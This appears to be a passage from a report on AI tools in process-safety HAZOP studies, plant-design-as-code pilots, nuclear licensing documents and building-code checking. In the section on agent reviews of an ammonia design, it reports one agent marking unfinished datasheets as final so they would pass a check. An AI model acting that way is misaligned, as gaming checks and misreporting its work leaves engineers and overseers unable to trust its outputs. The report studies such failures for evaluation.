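| Action | Measure how the mixture behaves at higher temperatures, provide a second water supply, redesign the pressure relief |

The team then has to check each safeguard against each cause. Opening the bypass helps if the control valve sticks, but not if the blockage is in a pipe that feeds both. The alarms may not sound if the temperature sensor is faulty, which is another possible failure on the Board's list. The rupture disk does not help once the second reaction starts.

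Anybody who follows the method will arrive at "no flow", but working out the consequence is much harder. A team that did not know about the second reaction might have written "batch overheats, disk releases pressure, product lost" and moved on. The Board thinks a comprehensive HAZOP would probably have shown that T2 needed to test the reaction. That seems right if somebody on the team had asked how hot the batch could get, because nobody at T2 had the data to answer. Morton's two analyses show that teams don't always ask such questions.

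HAZOP teams also mostly consider one failure at a time. A study with 72 scenarios has 2,556 possible pairs, and no team will discuss them all.

Descriptions of HAZOP tend to call it slow and expensive without giving hours. For example, Liang and Sin (2026) call it "highly labor-intensive" in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* but give neither hours nor a team size. Suppose a team of six engineers needs half a day for each of 16 nodes, to use invented figures. The study takes eight working days, or 48 person-days, and costs $38,400 at $800 per person-day.

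### Hazard lists written by language models

Language models can fill in HAZOP worksheets at almost no cost. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one by experts. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra content.

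However, only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which about 6 to 13 would have been valid. The models also favoured procedural safeguards, which rely on people following instructions.

Generated scenarios can score high on similarity even when few of them are valid. "Cooling valve fails closed, reactor temperature falls" shares nearly all its words with the correct row, but the temperature should rise. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o and other models that are now well behind the best, so a repeat with newer models would probably give better results. It should still count valid scenarios instead of matching text.

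Liang and Sin's system produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes. If an engineer needs three minutes to judge each row, reviewing them takes ten hours, 30 times as long as generating them. If only 30% are valid, the engineer spends seven of those hours on rows that are then discarded. Liang and Sin intend the output as a first draft for experts. They rely on experts' qualitative assessments of it because few industrial HAZOPs are available as a reliable standard.

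The expert worksheets are not necessarily complete either. The consultancy SynergenOG says in its article *AI in HAZOP* that teams often overlook important scenarios and may lack a specialist for a critical node. If a researcher had used Morton's 1995 analysis as the standard, a model that correctly listed a runaway reaction would have lost points because the experts had not listed it.

A better standard would be a plant whose hazards people learned about from an accident. Researchers could give a model the T2 design as it stood in 2007, without the accident report, and check whether its output includes a question about the solvent. The report may be in the model's training data, so they would need to use recent or unpublished accidents.

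Studies of related methods have had mixed results. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a structured AI workflow on a limited manufacturing case. The workflow took less of the experts' effort than traditional workshops, but produced a less complete list than experts did on their own. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, a study of car braking and electricity demand, concludes that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without human help, but could outperform human experts with careful design.

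The experts' contribution to a model's analysis can be hard to see. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, examined ChatGPT's risk analyses of machinery, which matched the reference answers after rounds of expert feedback. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. If an expert keeps correcting a model until it gives the right answer, the result reflects the expert's knowledge more than the model's ability.

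Software can at least ensure that a model leaves no cell blank. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a program that creates an entry for every control action and each of four ways it could be unsafe. For each entry, the model has to describe a hazard or explain why there is none. In a HAZOP, this would guarantee a row for "no flow", but filling in that row correctly would still require knowing how hot sodium reacts with diglyme.

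### A plant design as a folder of files

Many of these systems read the plant diagram as a picture. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) object in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* that this hides how the model extracts its information, so a misread valve may lead the model to report a wrong hazard without anybody noticing why. They instead convert the diagram into a network of connected equipment that software can search.

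In *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) propose going much further and storing the whole design as machine-readable files. Today, engineers who replace a pump have to update the diagram, hydraulic calculation, layout, instrument list and control logic by hand. In the proposed system, each item links to the information it came from. For example, a pipe's size links to a flow rate, so software can list what needs attention when the flow changes. Engineers can also try a change on a separate copy before adding it to the main design.

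Every proposed change goes through four layers of automatic checks. The table applies them to T2's reactor, with invented checks.

| Layer | What it checks | A check T2 could have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Files follow the agreed structure | The rupture disk's setting is a number with a unit |
| Consistency | Files agree with each other | The diagram and the datasheet give the same setting |
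| Physics | Balances close and equipment stays within its limits | The jacket can remove the heat of the intended reaction |
| Safety | The design meets selected safety requirements | The disk can release the hydrogen from normal operation |

All four checks could pass because the second reaction is not in any of the files. A formal proof with an incomplete specification has the same weakness.

The checks would still be very useful to an AI agent. If a check shows that a pipe crosses a walkway, the agent can move the pipe and run the check again. Moving the pipe may change the pressure drop and therefore the work the pump has to do, so the agent also has to rerun the physics checks. Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect agents to propose changes faster than anyone can check them, making verification the bottleneck. They want engineers to review and authorise every change.

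Their article is an argument, and its practical support consists of early pilots on individual projects. Schweidtmann (2026) says in *ChemE-as-Code* that the pilots used closed software and that their details are confidential, so outsiders cannot examine the claim of faster design. Demeyer, who ran the pilots, founded Acceleer, which develops commercial software for this kind of work.

### An ammonia plant with planted faults

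*ChemE-as-Code* also provides the first public measurements. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 turned a written brief into a preliminary design for a plant that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day. The design sessions cost $224 in model use, excluding all human time and the session that coordinated the work. No independent engineer has reviewed the design.

The HAZOP covers 16 nodes and 72 scenarios. It cost $11.83, nearly half of which went to review and corrections. In one scenario, a faulty temperature controller overheats the tubes of a furnace. The agents listed the high-temperature alarm but did not count it as protection, because it belongs to the control loop that has failed. This is good practice that a hurried human team could easily miss.

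Every entry is still only a proposal, because no HAZOP team has met. In the invented example above, a draft that shortened the team's meetings by a quarter would save $9,600, and making the draft free would save another $11.83. A poor draft could instead make the meetings longer.

Schweidtmann then tested the automatic checks, which contain 466 rules, by planting faults in the design. The checks caught all 19 faults he had written with the rules in mind. A separate agent session, which could not see the rules, wrote 12 more. The checks identified four of these, including an emergency shutdown that shared a sensor with the control system it was meant to back up. For five others, the checks reported only that something had changed, and for the remaining three they reported nothing.

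The checks missed ordinary faults, including a relief valve set to open above its vessel's design pressure and a valve that would fail open instead of closed. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for four out of 12 is roughly 10% to 65%, but this result is a much better guide than 19 out of 19 to how the checks handle faults their authors did not expect. An engineer can now write a rule that compares relief valves with their vessels. It will protect every later plant that uses the software, though a mistake in the rule would affect all those plants too.

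In another test, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. It took 49 minutes, cost $8.55 and changed 128 of the 161 files that another agent session had expected to need attention. The checks reported no errors. But the agent had not enlarged any pipes or vessels, and by its own calculation 36 pipes would carry fluid faster than their design allowed. The checks missed this because no rule compared flow with pipe size. The agent reported the problem, but an engineer who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

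T2 had made a similar change in 2005, when it increased its batch size by a third. The Board found no record of any further hazard analysis.

### When the designer and the reviewer share a blind spot

Agents also reviewed the ammonia design, recording 93 findings in 26 sessions. They found that the design had no plan for a burst tube in some heat exchangers, and that one agent had marked unfinished datasheets as final so that they would pass a check. The reviews were useful, but the reviewers ran on the same model as the designers. Schweidtmann and Demeyer warn that such a reviewer is not truly independent, and would treat its output as evidence for a human reviewer.

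An invented example shows why both views can be right. Suppose a plant has 105 hazards. A model has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 of them, but never finds the other five because it lacks the necessary chemistry knowledge. A designing agent built on this model lists 90 hazards and misses 15. A reviewer built on the same model finds nine of the ten that the designer missed by chance, which leaves six. A third session leaves about five, which further sessions with the same model cannot find.

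The team could not tell from comparing the lists that there were five hazards neither the designer nor the reviewer could find. Each lists 90 hazards, and 81 appear on both lists, so the reviewer has found 90% of what the designer found. If the two were independent, this would suggest that each had found 90% of all the hazards, for a total of 90 / 0.9 = 100. That estimate looks reasonable but omits the five hazards that neither can find.

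Using a different model helps only if it can identify some of those five, and models trained on much the same text may not. People have this problem too, as Morton's two analyses, done five years apart, missed the same hazard. The Board cites a 2006 survey of 180 US chemical engineering departments, in which only 11% required students to learn process safety. Two engineers from the other departments could work independently and both be unaware of runaway reactions.

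Giving the reviewer different information is probably more useful. A 1960 patent suggests that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal temperature, and a language model could search thousands of old patents and accident reports for such warnings. Someone would need to check the results. In the case study *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025), generative AI struggled to sort 800 safety recommendations consistently.

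A physical test can reveal a reaction that nobody has listed. The Board ran 12 laboratory tests of T2's recipe, using commercially available equipment. In the sealed tests of the full recipe, the second reaction burst a container that held less than a cup of liquid. T2's chemist had stopped about 6°C below the temperature where that reaction began.

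## Nuclear reactor licensing and AI-written safety documents

T2 could run its reactor without a hazard analysis because the rules did not cover its mixture. But a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States must explain in writing what could go wrong and why the plant would stay safe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must agree. NuScale spent more than two million labour hours preparing this evidence for its small reactor. In 2026, an AI tool drafted one chapter of a licence application in about a day.

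### What an applicant has to show

The NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant can operate safely. Its main evidence is the applicant's *safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and its safety systems and calculates what would happen in a range of accidents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) explains that the plant must withstand some of these accidents, called *design-basis accidents*, without harm to people or the environment. Engineers also estimate how likely worse accidents are at three levels: damage to the reactor core, escape of radiation from the building, and illness or death outside.

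NRC staff evaluate the report chapter by chapter. If they need more, they can send a formal *request for additional information*, which the applicant answers in writing. They can also conduct an *audit*, in which they examine the supporting calculations and test results, often in the company's electronic reading room. This can take several rounds. For one reactor, Kemmerer Unit 1, the NRC lists three sets of answers to audit questions between September and December 2024. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also reviews new designs.

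After a design is approved, a power company still has to apply for permission to build and operate the reactor at a particular site.

The Department of Energy (DOE) authorises some experimental reactors under a separate system. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory (2026) describe two main stages. A preliminary safety analysis confirms that the design meets its criteria, and a final analysis documents the reactor as built. An AI tool could draft much of the preliminary analysis from design files, but the final analysis also requires someone to inspect the plant.

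### What NuScale's half a billion dollars paid for

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation from Argonne National Laboratory, puts NuScale's design review at $500 million and seven years. It compares the cost with a $10 million target, which it attributes to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It compares the time with the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. According to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, the limit applies to the NRC's final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors.

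NuScale spent most of the $500 million producing evidence. It said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours developing the information for its application. *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman 2021), a letter from NuScale's head of regulatory affairs, puts the cost of the application and the review together at over half a billion dollars. The review took more than 250,000 hours, and the NRC charges applicants for every hour its staff spend. At an assumed $275 an hour, the fees would be about $69 million, or a seventh of the total. Neither source separates the rest into design, testing and writing.

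The seven-year figure may include work before the application. NuScale applied on the last day of 2016, and NRC staff finished their safety evaluation 44 months later, in August 2020. The rule certifying the design followed in January 2023, about six years after the application, according to Fortune (2023). An 18-month limit on reviews is better compared with the 44 months.

Even if writing the documents cost nothing, the $10 million target wouldn't cover the same work. At the assumed rate, all of it would pay for only about 36,000 hours of NRC review, a seventh of what NuScale needed.

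Unfinished engineering caused much of the extra work. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), NuScale applied before it had completed the required piping design. It also lacked test results for a device that keeps the emergency cooling valves from opening at the wrong time. Those tests took place during the review and led to numerous design changes.

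The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues. One concerned boron, which engineers dissolve in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed steam contains very little. The reaction could restart if enough of this diluted water flowed back into the core after emergency cooling started, and writing the safety documents faster would not have settled whether that could happen.

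### A licence chapter in a day

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the startup Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis from DOE's format into part of an NRC licence application. The reactor was a generic gas-cooled design from a DOE programme. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, and DOE says the same task typically takes a team four to six weeks.

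Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that this was chapter 5 of an application. The tool worked from three safety documents that experts had already written. Experts had also prepared detailed instructions for each step, covering what each section needs, how the two sets of rules correspond and which checks to run. The one-day figure presumably excludes that preparation, although a team could reuse the instructions.

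DOE says the tool "comprehensively identified" missing or incomplete information, but neither account lists the gaps. A preliminary analysis is incomplete by nature, so some of the gaps were probably easy to find. A better test would be to delete 50 facts from a complete analysis and count how many the tool flags as missing, much as chip engineers plant faults to test their testbenches.

An expert ("expert reviewers" in Everstar (2026)) then checked the draft for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. None of the announcements gives the length of the check, so the saving is hard to estimate. If a team of three would have taken five weeks, the work would have been 15 person-weeks. Reading 208 pages at ten minutes each would take about one person-week and leave a saving of 93%. Tracing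 every number to its source, at an hour per page, would take about five person-weeks and leave a saving of 65%.

The tool had some trouble distinguishing a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose the gas leaving a reactor is normally at 700 to 750°C and must never exceed 850°C. If a draft gives 850°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant at that temperature every day, with no margin left for an accident. A reviewer could easily miss the error because 850°C appears in the source documents.

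Even a perfect conversion shows only that the new document matches the old one. If the original analysis had overlooked the boron problem, an accurate conversion would leave it out too. NRC staff would still need to examine the calculations behind the document, and the simulations would still need to be validated against physical tests, as aircraft simulations do.

### Errors in an AI-drafted chapter

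*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial at Idaho National Laboratory and gives much more detail about what went wrong. The team used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter, which describes the plant and summarizes its safety case. The plant was a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real test facility that can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool searched the design documents for relevant passages, and the language model GPT-4o wrote the text.

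Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter, and the team examined one section more closely. They found errors such as these:

- The tool gave the leak limit of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The correct figure was 5,500.
- It described emergency cooling systems and boric acid control, which this reactor's safety case doesn't use.
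- It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times what the facility can host.
- It left instructions and conversations between AI agents in the finished text.

The last of these is embarrassing but harmless. The first could cause a false acceptance, because a building that leaks 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would fail the real limit but pass the one in the draft.

Many of the errors were plausible statements about nuclear plants in general. When the team let the tool use less relevant passages, the text included features such as secondary control centres, which many plants have but had no clear basis in this design's documents. A reviewer who knows nuclear plants well but not this design might accept such errors.

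The tool used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because restrictions on the government's cloud service kept the team from using anything newer. The team also gave the closely examined section to two newer chatbots, and both got the leak limit right. On four measures of quality, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5 out of 5, ChatGPT 3.3 and Claude 5. But in a passage that earned full marks, Claude wrote that two out of four channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, then described three channels in separate racks. The design documents may explain the difference, but a regulator would probably ask about it.

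The analysts estimated that starting from the AI draft would save about half the time needed to write the document by hand, but nobody timed either method. The conclusion that the trial "demonstrated" a 50% reduction is therefore too strong. Still, the estimate comes from people who write such documents, and newer models would probably save more time. The people who set up the tool were not nuclear safety specialists, and the study doesn't report how many hours they spent on it.

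Companies are adopting these tools anyway. NuScale Power (2026) announced in November that it was extending Gordian to licensing, quality assurance and several other departments after a pilot. It reports "efficiency gains" but gives no figures.

### Whether writing is part of the safety work

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, reject the use of AI to write nuclear licensing documents. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant's safety, explore trade-offs and explain why the plant is safe. They say that AI cannot support these aims, and that a tiny mistake in a licensing document can have catastrophic consequences.

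The first point is persuasive when engineers analyze a design as they write about it. An engineer who has to explain why a valve will open may notice that nobody has tested it. If a language model writes a fluent explanation instead, the engineer may check only the grammar. The point is weaker for Everstar's conversion because experts had already done the reasoning in the source documents.

The wrong leak limit shows how a small mistake could matter. But people make copying errors too, so AI and human drafts should be compared by how many errors remain after review. An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Two groups of engineers would prepare the same chapter for a design with ten planted faults, and one group would start from an AI draft. If that group found fewer faults, the draft would have saved time but reduced safety.

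DOE says experts will spend less time writing and more time reviewing. This would answer the objection only if they do spend more time reviewing.

### How much free drafting could save

Suppose drafting takes 20% of the effort of licensing a reactor. This share and the others in the table are invented. If drafting took no effort, the total would fall by at most 20%, because the rest of the work would take as much effort as before.

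| Change (invented figures) | Drafting | Analysis and testing | NRC review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Drafting takes half the effort | 10 | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Drafting free | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Drafting free, NRC review takes half as long again | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| A third less analysis and testing | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The real share could be smaller than 20%. NuScale's application ran to 12,000 pages, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*. At the rate of a hypothetical team of five that converts 208 pages in five weeks, converting 12,000 pages would take about 58,000 working hours, or 3% of the 2 million hours NuScale spent. Writing from scratch takes longer than converting, so 3% is probably too low, but writing would have to take nearly seven times as long to reach 20%.

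Drafting tools could save more if they also shorten the review. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) warns applicants that incomplete information will very likely raise their costs, because staff have to spend time obtaining what is missing. A tool that finds gaps before the company applies could save some of that time. Finding gaps may be more valuable than drafting, provided that the company does the missing engineering work instead of just rewording the application.

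### Routine questions and the NRC's capacity

Akshay Dave of Argonne and his collaborators analysed more than 1,200 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors. They found that 95% of the interactions between the NRC and applicants involved no "blocking" issue, a term that Dave's slides don't define. They propose that AI agents handle the routine exchanges and that formal requests go through a separate route. They project that a review would then cost $28 million and take 15 months.

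The projected 15 months would meet the 18-month limit, but the projected $28 million is almost three times the $10 million target. The projection also seems to use a different baseline from the $500 million and seven years shown beside it. The savings claimed in the slides, 65% in time and up to 77% in labour, would fit baselines of 43 months, which is close to the length of NuScale's review, and about $122 million. If these are the real baselines, the AI agents would save much less than the comparison with $500 million suggests.

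The 95% figure is a share of interactions, which can take very different amounts of work. Suppose an application leads to 1,000 questions, of which 950 take 10 hours each and 50 take 500 hours each. The routine questions account for 9,500 of the 34,500 hours, so eliminating that work would save 28% of the total. It can also be hard to tell beforehand which questions are routine. A request to clarify how much boron the water contains might look routine until somebody works out the answer.

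The NRC also plans to use AI. In *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, its chief AI officer, Scott Flanders, lists reviews of licence renewals, power increases and further reactors of a known type, as well as environmental reviews and first drafts of documents. Some of these uses are still under development, and the plan gives no results. Starting with familiar designs makes sense because staff can compare the AI's findings with earlier reviews. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, says in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* that experts are "always validating" the outputs. This human check matters more if applicants and the NRC use similar models.

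There is little evidence so far that AI has shortened an NRC review. In October 2026, the fuel company General Matter said the NRC had accepted its application for a uranium enrichment plant in "roughly half the normal amount of time", according to WKMS's *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter’s uranium enrichment operation* (2026). The company gave no reason for the speed. Acceptance only means the full review can begin. For NuScale, acceptance took about 11 weeks, so halving it would have saved five or six weeks out of 44 months.

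The reasons are clearer for NuScale's second design, a more powerful version of the first. The company applied on 1 January 2023, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power's Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025) reports that the NRC approved the design in May 2025, 29 months later. NRC staff already knew the basic design, and Power Magazine says they focused on the issues that most affected risk. Neither account mentions AI.

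Cheaper applications could also slow reviews by giving the NRC more applications to process. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 1960s the caseload of the NRC's predecessor grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half, leaving each employee with about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The NRC's outside advisory committee spent about 40 meetings on NuScale's first design and could not give ten designs the same attention at once. The paper therefore calls on Congress to ensure that key NRC offices have enough staff.

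### Asking for less evidence

The last row of the table shows a saving as large as that from free drafting. The NRC could achieve such a saving without AI by requiring less evidence, but it is hard to know which evidence an applicant can safely leave out.

Bergman proposes leaving more details to later inspections. One example is the shielding for the gaps around pipes that pass through the thick radiation wall. The NRC wanted more detail about this shielding than it had asked of earlier applicants. NuScale preferred to wait until it had settled the pipe routes, since engineers understand this kind of shielding well. Waiting seems reasonable here, as long as somebody checks the shielding later. It would have been a poor approach for the emergency cooling valves, because their design was new and tests led to changes.

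As a rough rule, a test is worth requiring if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. In a hypothetical example, a $5 million test for a flaw that would cause $1 billion in damage is worthwhile if the chance of finding the flaw is above 1 in 200. The chance may be far lower than that for a familiar part and far higher for a new one.

Bergman also wants the NRC to define which accidents are "credible". He says NuScale had to analyse some that were orders of magnitude rarer than one in a million per reactor per year. A hundred reactors running for 60 years would have about a 0.6% chance of an accident at the one-in-a-million rate, and a 0.006% chance if it were a hundred times rarer. Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing, so the case for ignoring the rarer accident depends on a calculation that may omit something. The first major US study of this kind, in 1975, left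 out several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, according to Guerra and Khlaaf.

Other proposals change when the NRC receives evidence, not how much it receives. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) argues that reviews can be shorter without reducing safety, partly by having companies and the NRC resolve more questions before the application is submitted. The NRC also encourages this, and NuScale's unfinished valve tests are a good reason to do it.

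The most contested changes are to radiation standards. US rules assume that any dose carries some risk, and they require plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Executive Order 14300, which has already led to more than 25 new rulemakings, directs the NRC to reconsider both principles. Guerra and Khlaaf object that no well-tested alternative exists and that political pressure is weakening the NRC's independence. Longstreth and colleagues are more open to reform, and want the NRC to assess whether keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable is still worth its cost. But they favour narrow changes, and warn that too much restructuring could slow reviews and damage public confidence.

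In the 1950s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor let a company build the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although the agency's own advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely. After the reactor reached full power, a problem with its sodium coolant caused two of its 103 fuel assemblies to melt, but no radiation escaped.

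## Building permits, automated rule checks and the engineer's responsibility

A family rebuilding a house needs a permit. The local authority compares the plans with zoning rules, which control where a building can stand and how big it can be, and with the building code, which covers safety and health. Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) reviewed the research and found that checking a design against all the relevant rules was still slow, manual work, even though many of the rules are numerical and software should be able to check them cheaply. They called a comprehensive automated system "a distant goal".

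### From a clause in the fire code to a computer test

Singapore's fire code says that the travel distance from any point in an apartment to its entrance door must not exceed 20 metres. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, use this clause as an example. A program can test it on a *building information model*, a digital model in which every wall, door and room is a labelled object:

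1. Find the rooms labelled as part of the apartment, and its entrance door.
2. Mark the walls and other obstacles that a person can't walk through.
3. Lay a grid of points over the floor.
4. Calculate the shortest walking route from each point to the door.
5. Fail the apartment if the longest of these routes exceeds 20 metres, and show the architect where it starts.

Suppose the farthest corner is 12 metres from the door in one direction and 16 metres at a right angle to that. The straight line from the door to the corner is 20 metres, so a program that measures only the straight line would pass the apartment. If a wall forces people to walk along both sides, the route is 28 metres and the apartment fails.

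The grid adds a small error. With points half a metre apart, the farthest spot can be about 35 centimetres from the nearest point, so a route measured at 19.8 metres could be 20.15 metres long. The program should use a finer grid for any result above about 19.6 metres.

Some questions are harder to answer from the text, and the programmer has to settle them, ideally with the fire authority. The clause refers to the "entrance door(s)", so an apartment with two doors might pass if the rule applies to the nearest door but fail if it applies to both. The clause also doesn't specify whether a route can cross a kitchen island. And if an architect labels a bedroom as part of the apartment next door, the program will measure the wrong rooms and may pass an unsafe design.

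### Rules that need judgement

British guidance for healthcare buildings has two requirements for children's play areas. The first is 2 square metres per child, assuming one child for every ten places in the waiting room and at least three children. A waiting room with 60 places therefore needs a play area of 12 square metres, which any program can check. The second is that the play area must be "safe and secure". A program could look for a door that leads straight to the car park, but someone would first have to think of that danger and every other danger the program should check for.

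In *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021) sorted more than 3,800 requirements from five such documents. They concluded that 53% could not be written as logical rules, mostly because they depend on human interpretation. Nearly all the rest were simple and needed only a few values from the building model.

Existing software could handle fewer. The researchers tried one document in Solibri Model Checker, a commercial program:

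| Requirements in the document | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 782 | 100% |
| Could become logical rules | 419 | 54% |
| Solibri could check | 221 | 28% |

Solibri found that one treatment room and three consulting rooms were too small, but its corridor check wrongly reported doors as inaccessible. The researchers could not see why, and warned that the same lack of transparency could hide cases where the software wrongly passes a design.

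These figures come from one country's healthcare guidance and predate today's language models, and other codes may contain more numerical requirements. They also count requirements, which is a poor measure of the time saved. If a person needs one minute to check each of the 221 requirements that Solibri can check and ten minutes for each of the others, automating the 221 saves only 4% of the time.

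### Language models as translators of the code

Programmers have traditionally converted written rules into machine-readable form by hand, clause by clause. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) calls this conversion the main bottleneck, and language models could make it much faster.

Shi and colleagues tested this with working programs that people had written for Singapore's codes. They asked language models for only the outline of each program, meaning the names and arrangement of its parts. They trained a small model on 664 examples and tested it on 68 more. They also tested five larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, giving each model only one or two examples per clause.

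The trained model's outlines overlapped with the human ones by about 29%, and the general models' by 4% to 13%. The measure lowers these scores by counting a part as wrong if it has a different name. Shi and colleagues cite a related comparison in which even human experts overlapped by only about 37%. The comparison with the general models favours the trained model, because it had learned the project's naming habits and some test clauses shared text or outlines with its training examples.

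None of these percentages measures how often the finished checks are wrong. A program that uses all the right names can still measure the travel distance through a wall, and unfamiliar names don't prevent a program from measuring it correctly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they rewarded structure instead of correct function, and suggest running the finished programs on test buildings. Such a test should include apartments with routes of 19, 20 and 21 metres, some with a wall blocking the direct path.

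*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire code. The best model got 90% right. Scores were usually lower when the questions didn't mention Hong Kong. The best model's score fell to 84%, perhaps because it was less clear which country's rules applied.

Fire engineers and architects also rated five sets of answers to open questions, giving average accuracy scores of about 57 to 65 out of 100. An answer with invented content still gets 30 points on this scale, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. The researchers excluded 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed strongly about how to rate the answers. For questions like these, the authority may have to clarify the rule before anyone can automate the check.

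Even a low error rate adds up across a whole building code. If a model translates each clause correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of translating all 200 clauses of a code correctly. But an engineer has to check each translation only once. If checking a clause takes a hypothetical $800 of the engineer's time, checking 1,000 clauses costs $800,000, or $80 per building when spread over 10,000 buildings. This saving disappears if a language model interprets the code afresh for every building, because nobody can check its interpretation in advance.

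### Singapore's CORENET X

In Singapore, project teams submit their building models to all the relevant agencies through one government platform, CORENET X. It had a soft launch for selected projects in 2023, according to GovInsider's *One-stop digital platform for built environment industry to be mandatory from October*. The Building and Construction Authority's *Circular for Updates to CORENET X Implementation Plan* made it compulsory for new projects of at least 30,000 square metres from October 2025. The circular scheduled all new projects to follow a year later, but a newer timetable has replaced that plan.

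The automated rule checker is a separate part of the platform, and a less advanced one. CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes three kinds of check:

- whether the file is readable and in the right format;
- whether the model contains the required information and the different disciplines' models line up;
- whether the design meets selected rules, such as those for headroom and the size of bicycle parking spaces.

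The first version will cover only some clauses, and more will follow. The page does not yet give a release date for the first version. BCA's *Technological Enablers* describes the checker as meant for "straightforward" requirements, such as geometric ones.

A BCA engineer told GovInsider that CORENET X had shortened approvals through better coordination between designers and fewer resubmissions. The article gives no measured figure for how much of this comes from automated checks. Putting everyone's drawings into one shared model could improve coordination and reduce resubmissions without any rule checker, because designers could see, for example, that a duct runs through a beam.

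Structural safety follows a different process, and a tool that measures bicycle parking spaces would not shorten the calculations and checking it requires. BCA's *Refinement to CORENET X Process* reports the industry's complaint that the detailed structural design of a large project is difficult to submit all at once because the calculations take time. An accredited checker also has to endorse the design for such projects.

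### Los Angeles after the fires of January 2025

The Eaton and Palisades fires destroyed thousands of homes, whose owners needed permits to rebuild. The state, city and county turned to eCheck, a tool from the Australian company Archistar that reads PDF drawings. In July 2025 the county launched a pilot for owners of single-family homes in Altadena and Sunset Mesa, starting with zoning (LA County, 2025). The city tested its own version, which the Los Angeles Mayor's Office described as voluntary.

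By January 2026, the city's version could check plans against the special zoning rules for rebuilding and against parts of the building code, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026). The table, based on LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), shows what the county's pilot covered in March.

| Kind of check | Example | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | A like-for-like house is at most 10% taller than the old one | Yes |
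| Dimensions | Room sizes, ceiling heights, window area | Yes |
| Fire safety shown on the drawings | Smoke alarms, extra rules for high-risk fire zones | Some |
| Structure | Whether beams and foundations can carry their loads | No |
| Energy, mechanical, electrical and plumbing | Whether the wiring suits the load | No |

The tool therefore covers some important safety rules, but it can only check whether the drawings show a smoke alarm. An inspector has to check whether the builder installed one. The tool also would not detect a beam that is too weak to hold up the roof.

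Archistar claims that a permit can take over 12 months and at least three reviews, and that its tool can cut this to one review and less than two months, or even to an instant approval. These are the vendor's general claims, and measured results from Los Angeles are hard to find. Archistar says the automated check itself could take up to ten working days during the first tests. Its staff also reviewed every plan, as Gordon (2025) explains on the company's website, so some of the human work had moved from the authority to the supplier.

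The formula from the first section shows why assuming one review per plan is optimistic. Suppose half of all plans pass the zoning review and 60% pass the structural review, independently. Then 30% pass both, and an average plan needs 3.3 rounds. If the tool eliminated every zoning mistake, the average would fall to 1.7. That would greatly help a family without a house, but 40% of plans would still have structural faults.

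### Who answers for an approved design

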